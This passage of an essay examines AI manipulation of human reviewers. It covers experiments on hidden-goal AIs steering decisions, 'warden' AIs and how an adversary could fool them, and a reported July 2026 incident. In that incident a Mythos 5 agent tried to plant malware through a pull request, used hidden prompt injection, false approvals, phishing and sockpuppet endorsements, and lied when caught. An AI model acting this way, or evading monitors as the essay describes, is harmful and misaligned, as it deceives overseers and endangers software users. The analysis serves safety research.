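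One reason is that the facts were probably in the larger models' training data, which left little for a debate to add, whereas the human participants mostly didn't know them. A model judge's score can therefore reflect its training data more than its response to the arguments.

It is also hard to give a model the kind of false belief that the opponent wants the owner to have. Carro and colleagues mostly did it by telling the model to judge from a certain point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave it good reasons. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate. The researchers caution that such a model may simply be weighing two conflicting instructions. A person who has come to believe something over several weeks is not following an instruction to believe it.

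The human studies are also limited by their short time scale. Carro and colleagues' participants each judged a single debate, and Rahman and colleagues' participants spent about eleven minutes on each task. The buyer's AI could talk to the owner throughout the negotiation, learn from her answers and return to the same idea whenever she seemed ready for it. Her own AI would have to notice which of her beliefs had changed before it could argue against them.

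## Experiments in which an AI steers a person's decision and another AI warns them

Changing the owner's beliefs may be easier than noticing that someone has changed them. Wei Dai argued in 2018 that it will be easier for AIs to corrupt a person's values than to protect them, because an attacker can measure its success while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

In the negotiation, the buyer's AI only has to watch which clauses the owner strikes. The shop's AI may see a message warning her that exit clauses often lead to lawsuits. The message could be manipulation, but a good lawyer might give her the same warning.

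Dai considered cutting the person off from all outside contact, which would have to include other people because a hostile AI could be speaking through them. Someone who is sure of their values could live with that, but someone who still wants to learn what is right would lose a great deal. Dai therefore expected such contests to favour people whose values are simple and fixed. Similarly, an owner with a single rule, such as never to accept a penalty for moving, could ignore the buyer's messages, but an owner who has to weigh 200 clauses needs to read some of those messages.

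### Whether people can notice

Dai compared people to image classifiers, which work well on ordinary pictures but fail on pictures altered to fool them. One commenter thought the comparison was weaker than it seemed. In their view, people's quick judgements may well fail in strange situations, but people can also reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge, which should help them notice when something is misleading them. The commenter added that explicit reasoning has worked in surroundings very different from the ones humans evolved in, whereas classifiers fail on pictures close to the ones they learned from.

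Dai granted that explicit reasoning might eventually lead some people, perhaps only a small fraction, to the right answers if they had enough time and friendly people to talk to. Until then, their reasoning is often wrong, and some false arguments are probably extremely persuasive. People can check intuition and reasoning against each other, since they feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, or a person can be confident enough in one to override the other. Dai thought this check often works against human manipulators, with exceptions such as cults and conspiracy theories, but doubted that it would work against a much more capable manipulator.

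Another commenter agreed that manipulating someone's values is much easier than deliberating well, but disagreed only about how much priority the problem deserves. Someone also suggested working on ways to avoid such contests, but this would not help an owner who is already in one.

The argument is about values, while the opponent in the negotiation only needs to change what the owner believes about overriding, which is probably easier. Experiments can test two parts of the dispute: how often an AI with a hidden goal changes a person's decision, and how often the person notices.

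### The figure of 35 to 56%

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The argument relied partly on human oversight. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, objected that current models "can sway human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection".

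The figure comes from DeepMind's own "decision sabotage" test, one of five tests of stealth that Phuong and colleagues published in 2025. The review doesn't state who made the decisions, what was at stake or what counted as detection. It also gives no rate for people whom no model had tried to influence, so the figure doesn't show how many decisions the models changed.

Barrett and colleagues consider their test weak evidence about stealth. They think it measures persuasion more than concealment, and that the results could also reflect the model's speed, weak oversight or time pressure on the user. The figure suggests that models can influence decisions, but it isn't an estimate of how often an opponent would succeed with a reviewer like the owner.

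### Experiments with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment in which 233 people made hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional conflicts. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI and rated them again. A comparison group talked to a neutral assistant, while the others talked to one with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option.

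| Change after the conversation | Neutral AI | AI with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option (money) | 28.3% | 61.4% |
| Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | 12.8% | 42.3% |
| Switched to the best option (money) | 31.7% | 5.3% |
| Switched to the best option (emotional) | 28.2% | 11.7% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches in the money scenarios: 35.8% with the neutral AI and 62.3% with the AI that had a hidden goal. By either set of figures, people often made bad choices even after talking to the neutral AI, and the hidden goal added roughly 30 percentage points. A third group talked to an AI that had the hidden goal and instructions on established psychological tactics. This group made about as many harmful switches as the group whose AI had only the goal.

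Most participants didn't seem to notice that the AI was steering them. About 87% of those who talked to the AI with only a hidden goal called it helpful. 13% of participants in the money scenarios and 8% in the emotional ones mentioned signs of influence. The researchers never asked whether the AI might have an ulterior motive, so these figures are a lower limit on how many people suspected something.

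In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran much larger experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. The model had a covert goal in every conversation. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in one version and not to deceive anyone in the other.

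On policy and finance, both versions were more effective than the cards on most measures. In the finance task, for example, more people put part of a bonus into the investment they had chosen. Results for health were mixed, and the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

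In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's messages when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two versions changed people's beliefs or got them to sign a petition. A defender that looked only for manipulative language would therefore miss much of the influence. The buyer's AI could steer the owner in a neutral tone by choosing which facts to mention.

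### Adding a warden

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested whether a second AI can protect a person during a conversation with an AI that tries to steer them. Their experiments have three roles. The *adversary* is a language model with a hidden goal, the *target* is the person or model it tries to steer, and the *warden* is another language model that watches the conversation.

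1. The adversary sends the target a message.
2. The warden reads the conversation and either sends the target a private note or stays silent.
3. The target replies to the adversary.
4. After the last exchange, the target makes a decision.

The warden can't see the adversary's private reasoning, block its messages or talk to it, and the adversary never sees the warden's notes. Each note gives a risk level (medium or high), a short explanation and one concrete piece of advice, and the target can ignore it. The warden has instructions to stay silent if a request looks routine or the target is already coping well.

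In the human study, 120 people recruited online each went through four scenarios. In two of them, chosen at random, the AI was honest, so that participants would not assume every AI was trying to trick them. Only some participants had a warden. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was an older, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden's effect varied between scenarios.

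| Scenario | What the adversary wanted | Drop in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points |
| File access | Access to the user's entire home folder | 39 points |
| Board pitch | The riskier of two business strategies | 38 points |
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 points (not statistically significant) |

The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden wrongly flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment scenario, it flagged an honest AI's focus on expected returns as possible manipulation, which encouraged some cautious participants to choose a worse fund.

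Some false alarms did no harm. In the file scenario, participants who had been warned usually offered the assistant a few specific files, so it could still do its work. In the board pitch, the warden led more people to the better strategy even though the AI was honest.

### What happened when the warden was weaker

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played every role. The 14 scenarios included a salesperson pushing an unnecessary subscription and a confined AI asking its safety operator for internet access. To study differences in capability, the researchers used a strong, a medium and a weak model from each of seven families. The strong model was always the adversary and the weak one was always the target.

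| Warden | Adversary's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| The same model as the target | 13.5% |
| The medium model | 12.8% |
| The same model as the adversary | 10.8% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from having a warden, however weak. The weakest warden was a second copy of the model it protected, so it had no additional abilities, but it could look for manipulation without also having to take part in the conversation.

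Some of the benefit probably came from suspicion alone. In a separate comparison, targets told to be sceptical resisted about as well as those helped by some of the wardens, though several wardens did better. But explanations also helped. The adversary's success rate was 23 points higher when the warden could send only a fixed warning with no reasons than when it could send full notes.

False alarms were more harmful in the simulation than in the human study. Across warden types, honest agents succeeded 14.8 percentage points less often, and adversaries succeeded in 12.3% of conversations. The wardens sent high-risk notes more than twice as often about adversaries as about honest agents, but sent medium-risk notes more often about honest agents.

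The rule used to measure the information in an override also applies to these notes. If one agent in ten is hostile and high-risk notes are exactly twice as common with hostile agents as with others, such a note raises the chance that the agent is hostile from 10% to 18%. A medium-risk note should lower the chance below 10%, so a target who took every note as a sign of danger would misread many of them.

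The simulation doesn't show that a very weak warden could protect a person. The simulated targets followed the warden's advice against adversaries much more closely than people did, and the human study tested only one warden. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulation to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people can be steered.

### Warnings and the problem of detection

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) is a larger human study that measures the effect of a warning separately from the difficulty of knowing when to give one. In it, 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. For about half of them, the chat window marked manipulative replies, named the tactic and explained which hidden goal it might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's goal than the other participants' did.

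But the warnings were based on the manipulator's own plan. Before each reply, the AI had to choose its tactic and goal, and the chat window displayed that choice. No real opponent would provide this information. Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was only moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model labelled the same replies, and its agreement with the two researchers was only 0.01 to 0.11, so the team gave up on this method.

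This supports Dai's view of the defender's problem, since warnings helped a great deal but nobody could reliably tell from the text when one was needed. The wardens may have done better because they could judge the decision itself without having to identify a tactic. In one investment conversation, the warden advised the participant to stick to a calculation of expected returns, which was sound advice whatever the adversary was doing. Hiring offers no such calculation, and the warden helped least there. The address clause is harder still, because a warden who doesn't know about the demolition can't see that the clause is dangerous.

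Another experiment found that people can resist steering without reporting it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with an AI that tried to steer them at set points. In one group, an animated dog barked and displayed a short warning whenever a separate program detected manipulation. This group followed the AI's steering 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people who got no warning.

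Warnings seemed to work less well when people had to write a reply to each one. These people followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other two rates. Two groups that read about manipulative tactics beforehand did no better than people without help. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the manipulative ones, and the groups with warnings didn't report significantly greater awareness afterwards.

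These results suggest that people can't be relied on to notice manipulation by reasoning about it, at least in ordinary conversations where they have other things to do. They also mean that the shop's AI couldn't find out whether the buyer had manipulated the owner just by asking her, because she might say no and be wrong. But a timely warning might protect her even if she never worked out what the buyer's AI was doing.

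### What the warden does for the owner's overrides

None of these experiments included an AI that learns from a person's decisions, but their error rates give a rough idea of what such an AI could learn. Suppose that one clause in ten is a trap, and that the buyer's AI always urges the owner to make the wrong decision, by striking a safe clause or approving a trap. Suppose also that she goes along with it as often as the participants in the human warden study did.

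| | Traps she strikes | Safe clauses she strikes | Chance of a trap if she strikes | Chance of a trap if she approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warden | 34.6% | 65.4% | 5.6% | 17% |
| Warden | 69.6% | 30.4% | 20% | 4.6% |
| Sound reviewer, no manipulation | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |

If a manipulated reviewer has no warden and strikes a clause, the clause is probably safe. A warden makes her strike a sign of danger again, though a much weaker one than a strike by a sound reviewer whom nobody has manipulated. In the earlier example of an action worth +1 or −1, deferring to a human is better than acting alone only if she errs less than 40% of the time. The AI would therefore have a reason to defer again if the warden lowered her error rate from 65.4% to 30.4%.

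The calculation assumes that both kinds of error are equally likely, which the experiment did not test. It also assumes that the shop's AI knows whether the warden is working. Without that knowledge, the AI might reverse the owner's good decisions.

A warden's false alarms can also lead to wrong decisions. Going by the human study, a warden is worth having only when at least one AI in five is hostile, assuming a wrong decision does equal harm whether the AI is hostile or honest. The owner already knows that the buyer's AI is working against her, but the warden may also make her distrust the buyer's true statements, such as the size of the parts it needs, and strike clauses that depend on them.

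### How an opponent could defeat the warden

The adversary in these experiments could easily overlook the warden. Its general instructions didn't mention one, it never saw the notes, and the simulated targets had orders not to reveal them. A capable buyer's AI would assume that the owner had similar protection and plan for it.

The AI steering the person could try to discredit the warden, the AI that warns her. It might tell her that such programs are too suspicious and ruin good deals, which would be partly true. She would have a reason to believe this if her warden had recently objected to a harmless email. Accusations of manipulation in a debate are similarly hard to judge because both sides can make them.

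Causing false alarms might work even better. The buyer's AI could write harmless messages in a pushy style and dangerous ones in a calm, factual tone. If the warden then warned her as often about the harmless messages as about the dangerous ones, its warnings wouldn't help her tell the two apart, and she might start ignoring the warnings.

The buyer's AI could also deceive the warden directly, because the warden reads the same messages as the owner. The wardens in the experiments were publicly available models, so the buyer's AI could test its messages on a copy of one, just as it could test them on a learned copy of the owner. This would give it the same measurement advantage that Dai described. A commenter told Dai that inputs that fool one model often fool models of a different design, so using several wardens might not help much.

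A deceived warden could leave the owner worse off than having no warden. She might take its silence as a sign that a clause is safe. If the buyer's AI convinced the warden that exit clauses are dangerous, the warden might warn her about the shop's AI when the shop's AI proposes one. She would then remove the clause on the advice of a program she trusts. Participants in the human study rated their trust in their warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average.

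Better information would make the warden harder to deceive. The opponent found the demolition application in the city's planning files, so a warden that searched those files could have warned the owner about the address clause without judging anyone's motives. But the shop's AI could have searched them too, and might then have spotted that trap without the owner or the warden. A warden is more useful when the owner already has the facts and somebody is persuading her to disregard them.

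The experiments also covered only short conversations, in which people made decisions for imaginary employers or invested made-up money. Nobody tested whether a warden still helps after weeks of contact, or whether people keep listening to it after it has been wrong several times. None of the participants oversaw an AI as their job, unlike the reviewer whom an AI tried to pressure at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026.

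## The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise when one of the AI agents taking part tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source program. To succeed, the agent had to persuade the program's maintainer, who reviews outside contributions and decides which to accept. The maintainer did not work for AISI and, unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, was doing a real job and had not signed up for a study.

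### The test

AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a problem such as finding a protected piece of data. In late July it was comparing an established range with a new one. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of these runs, an agent did something on the live internet that went beyond the test, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

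To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop these models from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents had not broken out of anything, and their instructions did not forbid deceiving people. In some runs, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, agents on the new, harder range had received the prompt for the old one by mistake. AISI found that this could lead an agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI doesn't think the wrong prompt fully explains the behaviour, because some agents with the right instructions acted the same way.

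The software developer Simon Willison was less surprised than AISI, calling it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets given the internet access and the missing filters (Willison, 2026). AISI had allowed similar access with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved.

### The attempt on the project

The agent searched the web for terms related to its task and found a developer with no connection to it. The developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records. The agent concluded that infecting the developer's software would give it control of the system it was supposed to attack. It opened an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and proposed a change to a network scanner called myNetwork. Such a proposal, called a *pull request*, takes effect only if a maintainer accepts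 it. The agent described the change as a fix for a crash, but it contained malware.

Besides relying on the maintainer, the agent hid instructions in a message on another of the developer's projects, intending the developer's AI coding assistant to follow them. It left other AI agents a false notice that the pull request was already approved. It also emailed people under invented names. Some emails contained malicious files meant to capture login details so that the agent could bypass the review and accept the pull request itself.

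Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a public warning. He had been looking for projects to contribute to, according to a Reuters article republished by Carrier Management (2026). The agent denied wrongdoing, edited the code to look harmless, and claimed that the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing. It then used a second account to pose as an engineer in Germany who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, which shows that it delayed this post "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account thanked the second for its independent verification.

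Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the pull request "for security reasons". AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but according to Reuters, Demir warned about it first.

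AISI discovered the episode separately on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

### What the agent believed

AISI's first report left open whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the internet as real and sometimes as part of the exercise. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described experiments on this question.

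During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers made such a summary for the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that described the maintainer as a "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the task from this summary in a simulation without internet access. The researchers also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

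With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules, but with 16 it continued the attack in all 25 simulations. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave a larger number of clearly invalid arguments than any other model they compared, and all of these supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One argument was that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. The researchers suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no detailed information about its training.

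This affects anyone who reviews an agent by reading its reasoning. If an agent has convinced itself that its target is fictional, its reasoning will not look like a plan to harm anybody. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, a monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason. Asking the agent directly, outside the task, may work better, since Mythos 5 often answered correctly once the summary contained enough evidence. Robinson and colleagues similarly found that models followed bad advice that the same models rated as harmful when asked separately.

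Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the original test, and six of them tried at least once to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other four in 8% or fewer. However, GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it saw were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 but also suspected more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test.

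AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. By October it was sharing transcripts with METR, which does not appear to have published a review yet. METR also has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate that company's incidents, which are separate from this one.

### Checking the code instead of the arguments

The first reason the review held up is that Demir could examine the code without trusting anyone's description of it. The agent could write a persuasive defence, but it could not change what the code had done when he ran it. In a debate before a human judge, by contrast, much of the evidence is what the debaters choose to mention.

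The check also protected Demir from false agreement. Suppose he had been 90% sure the code was malicious, and that an honest reviewer calls malicious code clean 20% of the time and harmless code clean 95% of the time. One endorsement from such a reviewer should lower his confidence to 65%, and a second independent one should lower it to 29%. But if the agent writes all the endorsements, they will appear whether or not the code is malicious, so his confidence should stay at 90%. Demir couldn't tell that the same agent was behind both accounts, but he didn't need to because he ran the code.

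Asking several people for independent judgements was one of the more promising remedies in the debate experiments. The incident shows how an opponent can exploit it by inventing the additional people. The buyer's AI could, for example, invent a former customer who writes to the machine shop's owner about a ruinous exit clause.

Testing the agent's code also carried some risk. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison describes, the agent briefly had access to the environment where a suspicious outsider tested its code. That environment was isolated, which kept the problem from becoming serious. The owner cannot test a contract this way, because she cannot sign the address clause in an isolated copy of her business and see what happens in three years.

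The project was also public, so although the agent could prepare its approach to the maintainer, it could not control who else read the pull request. Demir had no role in the project, and nobody had asked him to review anything. An outsider like him would not come across a confidential contract negotiation, although the owner could show a draft to somebody the buyer's AI doesn't know about.

### The advantage of a safe default

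The maintainer could also refuse the pull request. If it had been harmless, myNetwork would have kept a small bug for a while, and somebody could have proposed the fix again. The maintainer therefore needed only serious doubt to refuse, and did not have to settle the argument between Demir and the two accounts.

Suppose that accepting malicious code does 500 times as much harm as accepting a useful change does good, and that refusing has no effect. By the rule used earlier for contract clauses, the maintainer should accept a change only if the chance that it is malicious is below about 0.2%. If Demir's warning has raised that chance to 50%, the agent has to reduce the odds that the change is malicious by a factor of 500 before the maintainer should accept it. Confusing the maintainer doesn't help the agent, because a confused maintainer should refuse.

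An opponent that wants a refusal has a much easier task, as the invented warning about Alex's queen showed. If the maintainer initially thinks that one change in 1,000 is malicious, the opponent only needs to double that estimate to get a refusal. A safe default limits the damage from needless refusals but does not prevent them.

The agent in the incident needed the maintainer to approve its contribution, so it had to overcome a default of refusal. Persuading the maintainer to reject every outside contribution would have blocked its own. The objection to human review concerns an opponent that benefits when the reviewer refuses too much. If the buyer's AI persuades the shop's owner to strike the exit clause, for example, the shop faces ten years of terms it can't meet. Refusal is safe for the owner only as long as she can do without the clause or walk away from the whole contract.

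Refusing can be unsafe in software too. If a pull request repairs a serious security flaw, rejecting it leaves users exposed. A hostile agent could claim that the repair is malware and use a second account to support the claim. The maintainer would then have two risky options, and general caution would not help in choosing between them. The agent in this incident did not try this.

### What the refusal did not have to do

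The maintainer was protecting a program and its users. No AI on the maintainer's side had proposed the change or had to infer from the refusal which of its other plans might be dangerous. A maintainer who rejected everything would have kept this malware out just as well. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether a reviewer's decisions remain informative when a capable AI puts pressure on her.

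An AI could still have learned something from the discussion, because Demir gave a reason for his refusal. He said the pull request contained malware, which others could check. But the agent could read this too, and it responded by editing the code and considered starting again under a new identity. The owner in the negotiation also has to choose whether to give reasons. If she explains everything she strikes, her own AI can recheck related clauses, but if the buyer's AI also sees the explanations, it learns which dangers she knows about.

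The agent reached the people it wanted to influence, which is the first step of the objection. The second step is that the agent is better at persuading than they are at resisting. It failed to persuade the maintainer, but it shook Demir's confidence for a time. It never attempted the third step, which is to convince the reviewer that refusing is protective in itself. If the maintainer had accepted the code, this would have been the ordinary failure in which a reviewer misses a trap, in this case because of deception.

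### The narrow margin

AISI does not regard the outcome as proof that human review works. It judged that several attempts failed only narrowly, because people were alert and not because any technical safeguard would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. A single refusal is weak evidence, since maintainers who caught only one in five such attempts would still have had a 20% chance of catching this one.

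Much of the success was also due to luck. Demir happened to be looking for projects to improve his job prospects, and he kept investigating after two apparently knowledgeable people told him he was wrong. AISI's staff were not watching the runs live. They found the problem because the agent used Tor, which their general monitoring flagged as unusual. Another agent with the same plan might not have needed Tor.

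Agents can also repeat an attack far more often than people can. During the exercise, one agent posted public messages in which it offered to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used this material. If reviewers stopped 99% of attempts, ten in a thousand would still succeed, and one successful supply-chain attack is enough to reach everyone who installs the program.

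Some evidence suggests that technical barriers would help. In the later simulations, when Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the stated reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such a model might attack more often where the obstacles are smaller. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, as well as tighter limits on internet access.

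### Approving an agent's requests all day

Most people who review AI agents work under worse conditions than the maintainer did. A user of a coding agent may see a permission request every few minutes. The requests come from an agent the user chose and mostly trusts, and no stranger is reading the exchange.

According to Anthropic's account of how it built Claude Code's automatic mode, users approved 93% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, and a perfect reviewer might approve even more, so this rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. The concern is *approval fatigue*, in which people who receive many requests begin to approve them without reading them carefully. Anthropic's later study supports this concern, because paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands and did worse as the session went on.

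Such approvals provide almost no reassurance that a request is safe. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and people refuse 7% of harmless requests and 13.6% of dangerous ones, then only about one refusal in 500 concerns a dangerous request. An approval lowers the chance of danger only from 0.1% to about 0.093%. This calculation is rough because it combines ordinary users with paid testers, who may have cared less about the outcome, and because users also refuse requests for reasons other than danger.

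Routine leads users to approve too much, which is nearly the opposite of the problem raised in the objection to human review, where an opponent persuades the owner to refuse too much. In both cases, the decision depends less and less on whether there is a trap. An opponent could exploit users' fatigue by hiding a dangerous request behind enough harmless ones, without having to convince them of anything.

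The default is safe here too, because the agent usually waits if the user doesn't answer. But the user wants the work done, and every refusal delays it. The maintainer of myNetwork had no such reason to want a stranger's pull request.

*AI Agent Traps* (March 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, lists approval fatigue among the weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Its "traps" are the hostile material mentioned at the start, which need not do permanent damage. The paper sorts them into six categories by what they affect.

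| Category | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives, through instructions that people don't see |
| Semantic manipulation | How the agent reasons, through slanted wording or framing |
| Cognitive state | What the agent remembers or has stored as knowledge |
| Behavioural control | What the agent does, by making it take actions nobody authorised |
| Systemic | How many agents behave when they react to the same thing or to each other |
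| Human-in-the-loop | What the agent's human supervisor decides |

The hidden instructions for the developer's coding assistant are an example of the first category. The pressure on the maintainer resembles the last category, the human-in-the-loop trap, except that in such a trap the attacker reaches the supervisor through the supervisor's own agent. The compromised agent might wear the supervisor down with requests, or describe a harmful step in a technical summary that sounds routine. In the incident, the messages came from unfamiliar accounts, which gave Demir and the maintainer some reason to be suspicious.

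The owner of the machine shop might learn to distrust everything the buyer sends her and still believe her own AI's summary of the contract. If the buyer's AI hid text in a draft that made her AI describe the address clause as standard, she would have no obvious reason to check the clause. The buyer's AI would be manipulating her without contacting her, and cutting off the buyer's calls and emails would not stop it.

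Users can have some of the maintainer's advantages. An agent can first try a risky command in an isolated copy of the system, and its request can show the user the result instead of the agent's explanation. It would also help if agents asked less often, provided the remaining requests are the important ones. But someone has to decide which those are, and if the agent decides, it will not ask about a danger it has failed to notice or has reasoned away.
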